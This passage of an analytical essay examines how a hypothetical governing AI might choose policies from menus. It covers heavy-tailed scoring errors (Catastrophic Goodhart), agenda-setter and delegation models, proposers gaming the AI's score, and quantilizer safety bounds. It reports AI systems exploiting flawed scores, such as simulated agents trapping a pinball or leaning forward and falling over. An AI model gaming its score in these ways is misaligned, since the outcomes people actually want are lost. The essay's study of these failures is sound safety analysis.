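It also assumes that the 10,000 options differ in substance. Ten thousand variations on 20 ideas would add little, and AI-written ideas tend to resemble each other. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI answers in college admissions essays, unusual uses for objects, and solutions to a personal problem. Human answers were more varied in all three. The human ideas that AI rarely produced were no worse than the others, and on five of nine measures, such as creativity ratings and the writers' later college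 grades, they were associated with better results. Even the pooled answers from 66 models were less varied than the human ones.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the sameness partly to how people use AI, and suggests reducing it by having the AI take on varied roles and viewpoints. Neither study involved public policy, but together they suggest that a government would need to make an effort to get varied options from an AI, and that human proposals would still fill some of the gaps.

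### Rare, very large errors

The benefit of a wide search can disappear if a few policies have very large scoring errors. Suppose that one in 1,000 possible policies has an extra error of between 100 and 1,000 points in its favor, perhaps because it lowers recorded unemployment without creating any jobs. Any such policy will outscore all the ordinary ones. A set of 20 options has a 2 percent chance of containing one, but a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains one. The table shows the average true value of the policy the AI would choose, using invented figures for the rare errors.

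| Number of options | Bell-curve errors only | Rare huge errors, unrelated to true value | Rare huge errors, on policies worth −5 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

When the huge errors are unrelated to true value, searching 10,000 options is no better than choosing a policy at random, because the AI picks the option with the largest error. When the huge errors come with a large hidden downside, searching that widely does serious harm. Searching 100 options still does better than a menu of 20 if the errors are unrelated to true value, so the best number of options may be neither very small nor very large.

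*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. An error has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose errors are unrelated to true value. If their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the AI requires ever higher scores, the expected true value of the options it accepts falls back to the average of all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value keeps rising without limit. An extremely high score must come from an excellent policy or an extreme error, and whichever is more common at that level is the likelier explanation.

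Training the AI to write policies that resemble human ones may not avoid the problem. Developers train language models in a similar way, with a penalty that grows as a model's behavior moves away from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is not enough when errors have heavy tails. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce something that is mistakenly given an enormous score. Its average score then rises a lot, while the penalty stays tiny and the true value barely changes.

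The relationship between the errors and true value matters, and so does how often extreme errors occur. In the harmful case that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, true value falls faster when the errors have a somewhat lighter tail.

The measurements so far are mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Most of their tests suggested light tails, and when they deliberately searched for text with extreme scores, they found only modest ones. They caution that real errors are probably related to true value, and that heavy tails are common in the world. Scores for short pieces of text are also weak evidence of how an AI would score a pension system.

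Whether the AI should write options too depends largely on the tails of its error distribution, meaning how likely it is to make very large errors. If the tails are light, limiting the AI to a menu of 20 policies loses about half of the available benefit, but if they are heavy, a short menu protects the public. Ordinary testing may not show which is the case, because a trial of 50 policies has only about a 5 percent chance of including an error that affects one policy in 1,000.

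In this calculation, the protection comes from the number of options, not from who wrote them. Twenty policies drawn at random from the AI's own ideas would be just as safe as 20 human ones. Having people write the options adds protection only if they are less likely than the AI to write policies with huge scoring errors.

### Labeled mixed menus

A mixed menu would include both human and AI-written options and label the AI-written ones. A government could then limit the number of AI-written options, require independent review before one takes effect, or require that it beat the best human proposal by a wide margin. In the example above, adding 80 AI-written options to 20 human ones would raise the average result from 1.3 to 1.6 if the rare errors were unrelated to true value, but lower it from 1.2 to 1.1 if the errors came with large hidden harms.

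The social media platform X runs a similar system for Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too while leaving all the rating to people, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. X tells raters which notes an AI wrote. An AI writer has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes before people see its work. Its daily limit then depends on the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A writer with a difference of 10 percentage points can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a difference of 20 points can submit 500.

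Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the largest AI writer produced 41 percent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that people found helpful. Among posts with a helpful note that month, 42 percent had no human-written note and 30 percent had no AI-written one, so each kind of writer covered posts that the other had not. The 42 percent may overstate what AI added, since people may not bother to write a note once a good one exists. AI-written options on a policy menu could discourage human proposers in the same way.

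In an outside test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and center all viewed the AI's notes more favorably on average. But only 13 percent of the AI's notes were displayed publicly, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. A menu of both human and AI policies could have the same problem if its deadlines or order of presentation favored one kind of author.

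When people and AI write together, the results have been mixed. In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues found that about two thirds of the time, participants preferred the statements revised after their criticisms. But *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which covers 10,600 posts, finds that notes an AI had revised in response to human suggestions did worse than notes written by people or AI alone. A shortage of ratings seems to explain part of the difference.

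Community Notes can tolerate many AI writers because thousands of people with different views decide what appears. A governing AI would choose by a single score, which may favor its own writing. Hiding which options are AI-written would probably not help. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of AI-written research proposals, while the most advanced AI models distinguished AI-written proposals from human ones almost perfectly. A government could require human approval before an AI-written option is added to the menu, or have a different AI score the options, though similar models may share the same errors.

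Labels may also do less for the public than their supporters hope. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about policy proposals and found that the labels did not make them less persuasive. Labels also depend on sponsors admitting that an AI drafted their proposals. In an experiment across 11 countries, *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) varied the real author of research blogs separately from the author readers were told about, and readers rated the AI-written blogs marginally lower. A government could use this method to test its AI scorer, by changing only the label on a policy and checking whether the score changes.

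## The case that whoever writes the proposals would govern

A governing AI that can only choose among human proposals depends on the people who write them, and those people will learn how it chooses. They can then write policies that serve their own ends and that the AI will still choose. How much they can favor themselves depends mainly on whether they have rivals and on what happens if the AI rejects every proposal.

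### One proposer and a poor status quo

Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 describes a policy, such as how much a region spends on schools. The AI gives higher scores to policies closer to 50. The status quo is 20, and the only proposer wants 100. The AI would reject 100, which is 50 points from its ideal, because the status quo is only 30 points away. But it would accept 79, which is 29 points away. Policy would then move 59 points closer to the proposer's ideal and only one point closer to the AI's, even though the AI has the final say. A quantilizer would do no better, because it would have only one proposal to draw from.

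The example follows a model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). The agenda setter in the model is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve and makes them a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters can't choose the budget they most prefer, because only the official can put a budget to a vote.

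The worse the status quo, the more the proposer can get. If the status quo in the example were 10, the proposer could get almost 90, but if it were 40, the proposer could get just under 60. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Once a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on how bad the old one is. But voters with a terrible old bridge will approve a more expensive new one, so the department asks for more.

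Some rules that look strict therefore help the setter. Under zero-base budgeting, an agency's funding starts from nothing at each review, and the agency has to justify all of it. Romer and Rosenthal warn that this could raise spending on services a legislature would never allow to disappear. Similarly, if a governing AI's policies expired every few years, whoever wrote the renewals would gain power over any policy people could not do without.

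A sole proposer can also block changes it dislikes by submitting no proposal. If the proposer in the example wanted 0 instead of 100, it would submit nothing and policy would stay at 20, even though the AI would prefer anything between 20 and 80.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts are a good test of the model. Voters had to approve any school budget above a legal base, and if they said no, the budget fell back to that base. The base depended on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year. It varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and in many it was zero.

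Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. Earlier work that they review found that superintendents had the most leverage where the base was too low to keep schools open. A few districts did close their schools for months after voters rejected a budget. The paper's own estimates support the setter model and indicate that spending was higher because voters who did not know about state grants thought the fallback was worse than it was.

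A later rule change gives stronger evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that this "safety net" sharply limited the use of a low fallback to win approval for large budgets. A government that adopted a governing AI could copy the safety net by keeping the status quo tolerable.

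Setters in other places have had less power. In a study of 544 New York school districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Even a chooser who can only say yes or no restrains proposers. Feld and Matsusaka estimate in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* that mandatory referendums on new programs cut spending by 19 percent in the median Swiss canton. In the example above, the AI's veto likewise holds the proposer to 79 instead of 100.

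A proposer's power is not always bad for the public. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) fit a setter model to 7,511 elections on borrowing for school buildings in eight states. They find that voters prefer more classroom space, while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. In 2000, California lowered the majority these measures needed from two thirds to 55 percent. A simulation by Biasi and colleagues suggests that without this change, student achievement would have grown 19 percent less and house prices about as much as they did. Giving districts more room seems to have helped students even though districts and voters wanted different things. If a governing AI's score were wrong, a well-informed proposer might also do some good by pulling policy away from the AI's ideal.

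Oregon's superintendents had to guess what voters would accept, and they often guessed wrong. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first try, and four needed four attempts. Someone who could run a governing AI's published scoring rule on drafts could keep adjusting a proposal until they found the most extreme version that would pass. In this respect, the Oregon evidence probably understates how much power a sole proposer would have.

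### Making one proposal after another

An agenda setter who can make several proposals in a row may get everything it wants. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes a series of proposals before a deadline. Voters compare each proposal with the winner of the previous vote, and the last winner becomes law.

One of their examples has four policies. The setter likes A best, then B, C and D, and the status quo is D. Three voters rank the policies as follows.

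| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

The setter first proposes C, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to D. Then it proposes B, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to C, and finally A, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to B. The group ends up with A, although all three voters prefer D, the original status quo, to A.

Voters who foresee this still can't prevent it. If D survived to the last round, the setter would propose C and win, so D can't be the final result. Voters 1 and 3 vote yes in the first round because that leads to A, which they prefer to B, the result of voting no.

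The setter's success depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy except the setter's favorite, there must be another that both the setter and a majority prefer. If this holds and there are enough rounds, the setter always gets its favorite policy. If it fails, the setter can't get its favorite from some starting points. The condition nearly always holds in standard models where a policy covers three or more separate issues. It also holds when a setter can add payments or local favors to a proposal, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. Earlier studies found that the setter is much weaker when bargaining has no deadline.

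A governing AI with one fixed score would mostly avoid this trap, which gives it an advantage over a legislature. Its preferences cannot form a cycle, because each policy has a single score and the policy with the highest score beats all the others. In the school-spending example, a proposer who got 79 in the first round could get no further, because the AI gives every higher amount a lower score.

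A government could lose that advantage if it had three AIs vote in order to protect against the errors of any one of them. Three AIs with the rankings in the table would go from D to A just as the voters did. Averaging the AIs' scores would avoid the problem, because each policy would still have a single score.

### Turning down small improvements

The proposer in the first example gets 79 because the AI accepts anything that beats the status quo. If the AI announced that it would accept only policies between 45 and 55, the proposer would offer 55. Economists who study delegation, where one party finds the options and another approves them, have worked out how demanding the chooser should be.

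*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) starts with a regulator who must approve company mergers. Suppose a firm has two possible mergers (the numbers here are invented). One would raise its profit by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. The other would raise its profit by 5 and benefit consumers by 5, for a total gain of 10. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total gain, the firm proposes the first because it is more profitable. If the regulator approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, the firm has to propose the second, and society gains 10 instead of 6. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter rule blocks it and society gains nothing.

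Armstrong and Vickers show that when the proposer may have several projects to pick from, the best rule rejects some that would help the chooser, and is stricter the more the proposer stands to gain. But if proposers have to work to find projects, the chooser may do best by accepting a few that are slightly harmful, because a very strict rule would discourage proposers from searching.

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) proves that a very simple rule limits how much the chooser loses by leaving the search to a proposer. The proposer examines a number of possible policies and submits one, and the chooser accepts it if its value to the chooser passes a fixed threshold. With the right threshold, the chooser can expect at least half the value it would get by examining the same policies itself and taking the best, however different the proposer's aims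 are.

The bar is set so that the best of the examined policies has an even chance of exceeding it. Half the time, then, at least one policy passes, and a proposer who would rather have some policy accepted than none will submit one that passes. The chooser then gets at least the value of the bar. It may get more, because whenever one policy passes, there is at least an even chance that no other does, and then the proposer can't substitute a worse one. Together these two gains come to at least half the expected value of the best policy. If the proposer's preferences are unrelated to the chooser's, the guarantee rises to about 63 percent of that value.

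This is a strong reply to the claim that proposers would govern, but to set the bar, the AI must know how many policies the proposer examined, and it might not. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the proposer examined 10 policies, so the right bar is 93.3. If the AI thought the proposer had examined 100, it would set the bar at 99.3. The chance that at least one of the 10 would pass is then only about 7 percent, so the region would nearly always keep the status quo.

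Kleinberg and Kleinberg also assume that the chooser judges each proposal's value correctly, so a bar that protects the AI from proposers does not protect the public from the AI's mistakes. If the AI's score misses a hidden cost, the guarantee covers half of the best score, which may be worth little to the public. In the earlier example, the plan that moved laid-off workers onto health benefits had the highest score, so any bar low enough to admit the better plans would admit it too.

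An AI also has to keep to its bar even when that means turning down policies it scores above the status quo. If proposers expect it to give in, they will offer 79 again. Software could enforce the bar, but the public might not tolerate that, because a refusal can do harm, as the school closures in Oregon show.

Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, look for a rule that works even if the chooser has no idea which projects to expect. They stress that the chooser must be able to reject everything. If the chooser has to pick something, the proposer submits only its favorite and gets it. A law requiring a governing AI to adopt one of the proposed policies would therefore let a sole proposer decide.

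In their solution, the chooser accepts an excellent project for certain and accepts a weaker one with a probability that falls as the proposer's own gain rises. Letting the proposer submit two projects helps a great deal. In an invented example, project X is worth 10 to the proposer and 2 to the public, while Y is worth 4 to the proposer and 10 to the public. If the chooser would accept X alone half the time, submitting only X gives the proposer 5 on average and the public 1. If the proposer submits both, the chooser can pick X one time in six and Y otherwise. The proposer still gets 5 on average, so it has no reason to hide Y, but the public now gets about 8.7.

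This lottery differs from a quantilizer because its odds depend on how much the proposer gains. A governing AI could estimate this gain for a company seeking a subsidy, but it would have more trouble doing so for a political party.

### Competition between proposers

Competition between proposers can have much the same effect as a minimum score. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) extends the delegation model to several proposers, each with a private set of options. Suppose one party has policies that the AI scores at 90, 75 and 60, and a rival has policies that it scores at 70 and 40. Each party prefers its lowest-scoring policy. If each knows all the other's options, the first party submits the policy scored at 75, because the rival would beat 60 by submitting 70.

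In general, the AI gets at least the best score that the runner-up could offer, without setting a bar or knowing how many options anyone examined. But if the rival's best policy scored only 10, the first party could win with 60. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when one proposer is far stronger than the rest, competition alone guarantees the chooser almost nothing. Such an imbalance could easily occur in politics, where a finance ministry has hundreds of analysts and a residents' group has none.

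Competition can also fail when proposers don't know which policies their rivals could submit. A proposer gains little by winning with a policy it dislikes, so it may submit its favorite even if that policy has only a small chance of being chosen. If they all do this, each submits the option that is worst for the chooser. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct a case where this happens even though the proposers are evenly matched. A government could reduce the risk by publishing all drafts and letting proposers revise them before a final deadline.

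### When competition delivers the AI's mistake

In the school-spending example, suppose one proposer wants 0 and another wants 100. If the first offers 30, the second can win with 69, which is closer to the median voter's preferred 50. The first can answer with 32, the second with 67, and so on until both offer 50. As Romer and Rosenthal explain, standard election theory likewise predicts that two candidates will both promise what the median voter wants.

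If 50 is the best policy, competition works perfectly. But if the AI's score omits something and the best policy is actually 35, the rivals still offer 50, because that is what wins. Their proposals reproduce the AI's error in full, and leave it no better option to choose even by accident.

| Who writes the menu | Policy chosen | Distance from the AI's ideal (50) | Distance from the true best (35) |
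|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer who wants 100 | 79 | 29 | 44 |
| The same proposer, when the AI accepts only 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 | 20 |
| Two rivals who want 0 and 100 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Four people who ignore the score and offer 10, 30, 40 and 70 | 40 | 10 | 5 |

The four people who ignore the score produce the best result, though the AI rates it lower than what the rivals offer. This was partly luck, because the AI would have picked 52 if one of them had offered it. Still, people who propose sincerely should tend to offer what they know to be good, rather than whatever the AI rewards. The main argument for human menus was that they contain knowledge the score lacks, and competition for the AI's approval removes that knowledge.

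It can also undo the protection of a short menu. Suppose 20 proposers each write 500 drafts, score them with the AI's published rule, and submit the highest-scoring one. The AI sees only 20 policies, but its top choice is the highest-scoring of all 10,000 drafts, as if it had searched them itself. If the score has rare, very large errors that hide serious harms, searching that many drafts is as dangerous as in the earlier calculation, even though people wrote every draft.

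The comparison assumes that proposers care only about winning. Many would search a narrower range of policies because they want a particular kind. But the job-training program managers Courty and Marschke studied learned to game their targets even though they couldn't test thousands of plans in advance.

### Pandering, decoys and padded costs

Public-spirited proposers can distort a menu too. Suppose an expert panel knows of a plan with a true value of 80 that the AI would score at 55, and another with a true value of 65 that the AI would score at 70. The status quo scores 60. The better plan would lose to the status quo, so the panel submits the other one.

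Economists call this pandering. In a 2013 model by Che, Dessein and Kartik, an adviser knows how good each project is but can only make a recommendation. Guo and Shmaya report that one remedy in that model is for the decision maker to choose at random between the recommendation and a default project. A governing AI that sometimes kept the status quo for no visible reason would be hard to defend in public. It would be simpler to let experts submit the plan they actually prefer, along with evidence that a score is wrong.

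Proposers might also add policies they don't expect to win. Shoppers are more likely to pick a product when a clearly worse version is next to it, and a decoy policy could work the same way on an AI that judges proposals by comparing them with each other.

Suppose the AI rates the proposed policies on jobs and on pollution cuts, giving 0 to the worst and 1 to the best on each measure, and adds the two ratings. Plan A creates 100 jobs and cuts pollution by 40 tons, while plan B creates 60 jobs and cuts pollution by 70 tons. Each plan is best on one measure and worst on the other, so they tie at 1. Then A's sponsor submits a hopeless plan with 60 jobs and no pollution cuts. A's cut of 40 tons is no longer the worst, so its total rises to about 1.57 and it wins. B's sponsor could then reverse the result by submitting a plan that creates no jobs and cuts 40 tons.

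Decoys have no effect if the AI scores each policy separately against the status quo. Officials could check this by adding worthless proposals to a test menu and seeing whether the AI's ranking of the others changes. If the AI is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-ranked options, officials would also need to stop sponsors from submitting many copies of a proposal to raise its chance of being picked.

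Padded cost estimates are harder to prevent. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Suppose a city has $1 million and funds projects in order of votes per dollar, skipping any it can no longer afford. Three projects would each actually cost $300,000, and they receive 900, 700 and 500 votes. If the proposals state their true costs, the city can fund all three.

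The sponsor of the most popular project can do better by asking for just under $540,000. The project then ranks second in votes per dollar, narrowly ahead of the least popular one. The city pays $300,000 for the first-ranked project and almost $540,000 for this one, which leaves too little for the third, so 500 voters get nothing. The sponsor gets nearly $240,000 more than the project needs.

The sponsor has used the same method as Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent, except that the alternative is the next project in line rather than the status quo. A governing AI would face this problem whenever a policy came with a budget. Independent cost estimates and paying only for documented expenses would help, but sponsors usually know more about their costs than an auditor does.

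### Keeping the scoring rule secret

All these tactics are easier when proposers know how the AI scores policies, so a government might keep the scoring rule secret. Suppose the sole proposer in the first example knows only that the AI's ideal lies between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. An AI with an ideal of 40 would accept proposals up to just under 60, and one with an ideal of 60 would accept proposals up to just under 100. Each point above 60 therefore lowers the chance of acceptance by 2.5 percentage points. If the proposer values every point equally, its best offer is about 60, compared with about 80 when it knows the AI's ideal is 50.

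Much of this benefit disappears if the proposer can try again. With two attempts, and an AI that accepts anything better than the status quo, the best plan is to offer 80 first, which succeeds half the time, and then 60 if that fails, for an average result of 70. Oregon allowed repeated votes, and the theory that Ladha and colleagues tested predicts a similar series of shrinking proposals. But they found no sign that superintendents learned from the votes they lost. Proposers with modern software would probably learn faster, since they could train a model on the AI's past decisions to predict the next one.

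Keeping the AI's preferences secret would make pandering harder, because experts who don't know them may as well submit what they think is best. But it would also weaken competition, because proposers couldn't be sure of making the AI a better offer than their rivals. Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume that proposers know what the chooser values.

Secrecy would do the most harm to accountability. A proposer whose plan lost could not find out why, and citizens could not check whether the AI treated similar plans alike. There would also be no judge to answer for the decision, unlike in the Wisconsin sentencing case. Secrecy would also favor insiders, because a ministry or company that learned the rule could shape its proposals to fit while its rivals guessed.

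A government could keep the scoring rule secret only until each decision is made. Before proposals open, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the rule, a short code that would change if anyone altered the rule. After the decision, it could release the full rule so that anyone could confirm it matched the fingerprint. The public could then check the decision, but proposers would also know the rule, so the government would have to change it before the next round. A rule that changes every round is hard for citizens to judge and for proposers to trust.

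## Whether the mathematical safety bound survives

The main technical reason to prefer a quantilizer to an AI that always takes the highest-scoring proposal is that Jessica Taylor proved a limit on the quantilizer's expected harm, relative to picking from the base distribution at random. As MIRI summarizes it, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 causes at most 10 times as much expected hidden harm as random picking, and one with a q of 0.01 causes at most 100 times as much.

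The proof is short and sound, but the bound it gives is a multiple of the proposed policies' average hidden harm, which has to be established separately. The bound is useful to a governing AI if that average is low to begin with and stays low once people know how the AI chooses.

### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer keeps only the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. An option with probability D in the base distribution now has probability D/q if it is kept, zero if it is dropped, and something in between if it straddles the cutoff. The quantilizer therefore never picks any option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would.

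The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q, where k is the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Expected hidden cost is the sum of each option's hidden cost multiplied by the probability of choosing it. Compared with the base distribution, the quantilizer raises no option's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, and no hidden cost is negative, so the sum grows by at most the same factor.

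In the example of the region that lost its employers, one of the 20 equally weighted proposals had a hidden cost of 100 and the others had none, so k is 5. With q at 0.25, the bound is 20. The quantilizer draws from five proposals, including the harmful one, and picks that one a fifth of the time, so its expected hidden cost is exactly 20. With q at 0.05, the AI takes the top proposal and the bound rises to 100, which gives no protection because none of the proposals has a higher hidden cost than that.

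The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the bound would hold even if the AI ranked the proposals in the worst possible order. This is the bound's main appeal, because nobody has to know how the AI's values are wrong.

Taylor also proved that no rule respecting the cap of 1/q achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer gives the best option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on. A rule that exceeds the cap for some option has a weaker guarantee, since all the hidden harm might come from that option. If the rule can pick something outside the base distribution, there is no limit on the harm.

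This rules out some methods that sound cautious. For example, an AI might raise each proposal's score according to how typical it is of what people do, then choose the proposal with the highest score. But it would still put all its probability on one proposal, which on a menu of 20 is 20 times that proposal's original share. Carey points out that methods like this can do unlimited harm when the range of options is continuous.

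The value the quantilizer can guarantee is the average score of the proposals it keeps, minus k/q. The table shows this guarantee for the same menu, assuming each of the fifteen lesser proposals scores 30.

| q | Average score | Guarantee if k is 5 | Guarantee if k is 10 | Guarantee if k is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random draw) | 40 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 50 | 30 | −10 |
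| 0.1 | 85 | 35 | −15 | −115 |
| 0.05 | 90 | −10 | −110 | −310 |

If k is 5, a q of 0.25 gives a much better guarantee than either a random draw or the top proposal, but if k is 10, it gives no better guarantee than a random draw. Above 10, the safest way to choose from this menu is a random draw from all 20 proposals, and above 40 it is safer to keep the status quo. The value of a quantilizer depends heavily on k, which nobody can observe directly.

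### When the score misses benefits as well

Taylor's bound covers policies that turn out no better than their scores. Real policies sometimes turn out better, and Carey shows that this can change whether it is safest to quantilize, to take the top-scoring option, or to draw at random from the base distribution (which Carey calls imitation). The condition on the base distribution becomes that hidden harms minus hidden benefits average at most k.

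Suppose a policy can be at most 10 points better than its score but any amount worse. The quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but that guarantee is weaker than before. On the menu of 20, nineteen proposals could each have a hidden benefit of 10 while the last had a hidden cost of 290, and the average proposal would still lose 5 points. A quantilizer with q at 0.25 that drew from the harmful proposal and four others would lose 50 points on average instead of 20. In general, the possible loss grows by (1/q − 1) times the largest hidden benefit.

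The quantilizer loses its advantage if hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits have none. Taking the top proposal then guarantees its score minus the largest possible harm, while imitation guarantees the average score minus k. Carey proves that no method can guarantee more than the better of these two. In the example, imitation guarantees 35 and the top score is 90, so taking the top proposal is safer if every policy's hidden harm is less than 55 points. Much ordinary policy may be like this, and a government that trusted courts, budgets and elections to limit the damage would have a good case for letting the AI take the top proposal.

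If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only imitation, meaning a random draw from the human proposals, guarantees anything. An enormous hidden benefit in a proposal the AI neglects could offset an enormous hidden cost in one it favors, so the average across all the proposals would look fine even though any departure from a random draw could be ruinous.

A government could avoid most of these complications by counting only the harms. If the average hidden harm is 5 when hidden benefits are counted as zero instead of subtracted, the original bound of 20 holds however large the benefits are. But this takes better evidence than a finding that past policies turned out about as well as expected on average, because many pleasant surprises could offset a few disasters in that average.

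### Tests in three simulated environments

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple simulations. In each one the AI had a flawed score, and the base distribution came from recordings of people playing.

| Environment | What the score rewarded | What the designer wanted | What an AI that only maximized the score did | How quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
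| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q at 0.01, about the same with larger q |
| Video Pinball | The game's own score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the pure maximizer in all three environments, which supports the basic idea. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, so Carey's summary that quantilizing outperforms the alternatives is too generous. The theory also failed to predict where quantilizing would work. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only make the true result worse than the score. Yet quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation there.

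One likely reason is that the quantilizers had to learn from small samples. Carey had 380 recorded games of Video Pinball, so the best tenth was only 38 games, which a neural network then had to copy. A government choosing from a written menu would not have this problem because it would have no quantilizer to train.

The simulations were also too easy because the people who recorded the games did not know how a quantilizer would use them, or at least had no reason to mislead it. Nobody played badly to get an AI to copy the mistake, but people who propose policies may want the AI to choose something that harms others.

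### Proposals that nobody expects to become law

Taylor's suggested base distribution consists of actions that people would be likely to take. Most policy proposals are different, because their sponsors expect other people to stop or change them. A legislator can put forward a badly drafted bill to make a point, knowing that committees, a second chamber and perhaps a court will review it.

Most bills drafted for the US House of Representatives are filtered out before they become law. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reports that the House's drafting office prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). Members introduced 10,564. Session totals in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) show that about 180 House measures became law, which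 is about 1.7 percent of the number introduced and 0.6 percent of the number prepared. Including Senate measures, 274 became law, with 34 in the first session, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress*, and 240 in the second, according to the National Archives.

Many bills fail because they run out of time, and others because they become part of a larger bill, so a failed bill is not necessarily harmful. The drafting office may also prepare several versions of one idea. But some of the drafts had received very little checking. Burke explains that legislative proposals serve various legitimate purposes and that not every client wants a full legal review, so the office now offers to format a client's text without reviewing it. If a governing AI could enact anything on the menu, drafts like these could become law.

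Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing system enacts 20 of every 1,000 proposals and stops the other 980. The enacted proposals have an average hidden cost of 1, and the stopped ones have an average hidden cost of 10. Someone who studied only enacted laws would set k at 1 and expect a quantilizer with q at 0.25 to have a hidden cost of at most 4. But if the quantilizer chooses from all 1,000 proposals, k is about 9.8 and the bound is about 39.

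Estimating k for the other 980 is hard because nobody has seen what they would do. Even a review of enacted laws could easily miss the rare disasters that account for most of the average.

A government could not solve this by using enacted laws as the base distribution. Enacted laws seem safer partly because many of them do little. More than 40 of the laws Congress passed in the second session only name post offices. A random draw from old laws would also rarely produce an answer to a new problem.

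A more practical repair is to screen proposals before the AI scores them. Reviewers would remove proposals that are unlawful, unworkable or dangerous, and the quantilizer would draw from the rest. But screening can make things worse if reviewers miss the harmful proposals. Suppose they remove ten of the 20 and leave the one with a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden harm rises from 5 to 10, and the bound at a q of 0.25 rises from 20 to 40. Removing ten proposals at random would have an even chance of catching the harmful one, so the expected bound would stay at 20. Screening lowers the expected bound only if reviewers are better than chance at spotting harms that the AI's score omits.

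Human reviewers might well be able to screen out harmful proposals, since people may notice harms that are hidden from the AI. An experienced benefits official might see at once what is wrong with moving laid-off workers onto health benefits. Screening would give the reviewers some power over the agenda, though, and a government that adds it should also raise q. If half the proposals survive, each survivor's share doubles, so a q of 0.5 on the shorter list keeps the original cap of four times a proposal's original share.

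### Buying weight on the menu

In Taylor's base distribution, bizarre actions are unlikely because people rarely take them. MIRI relies on this to answer the worry that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to an AI that maximizes without limit. A menu that weights every proposal equally lacks this protection. Suppose one citizen among millions proposes letting the AI invent policies without a human menu, and the proposal gets onto a list of 20. It then has 5 percent of the weight, and a quantilizer with q at 0.25 could choose it 20 percent of the time.

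Sponsors can also increase their weight by submitting more proposals. Someone with two of the 20 proposals has 10 percent of the weight. If both score in the top five, that person has a 40 percent chance of winning with q at 0.25. By adding four near-copies, the sponsor would have six of 24 proposals, enough to fill every place in the top quarter if they all score well.

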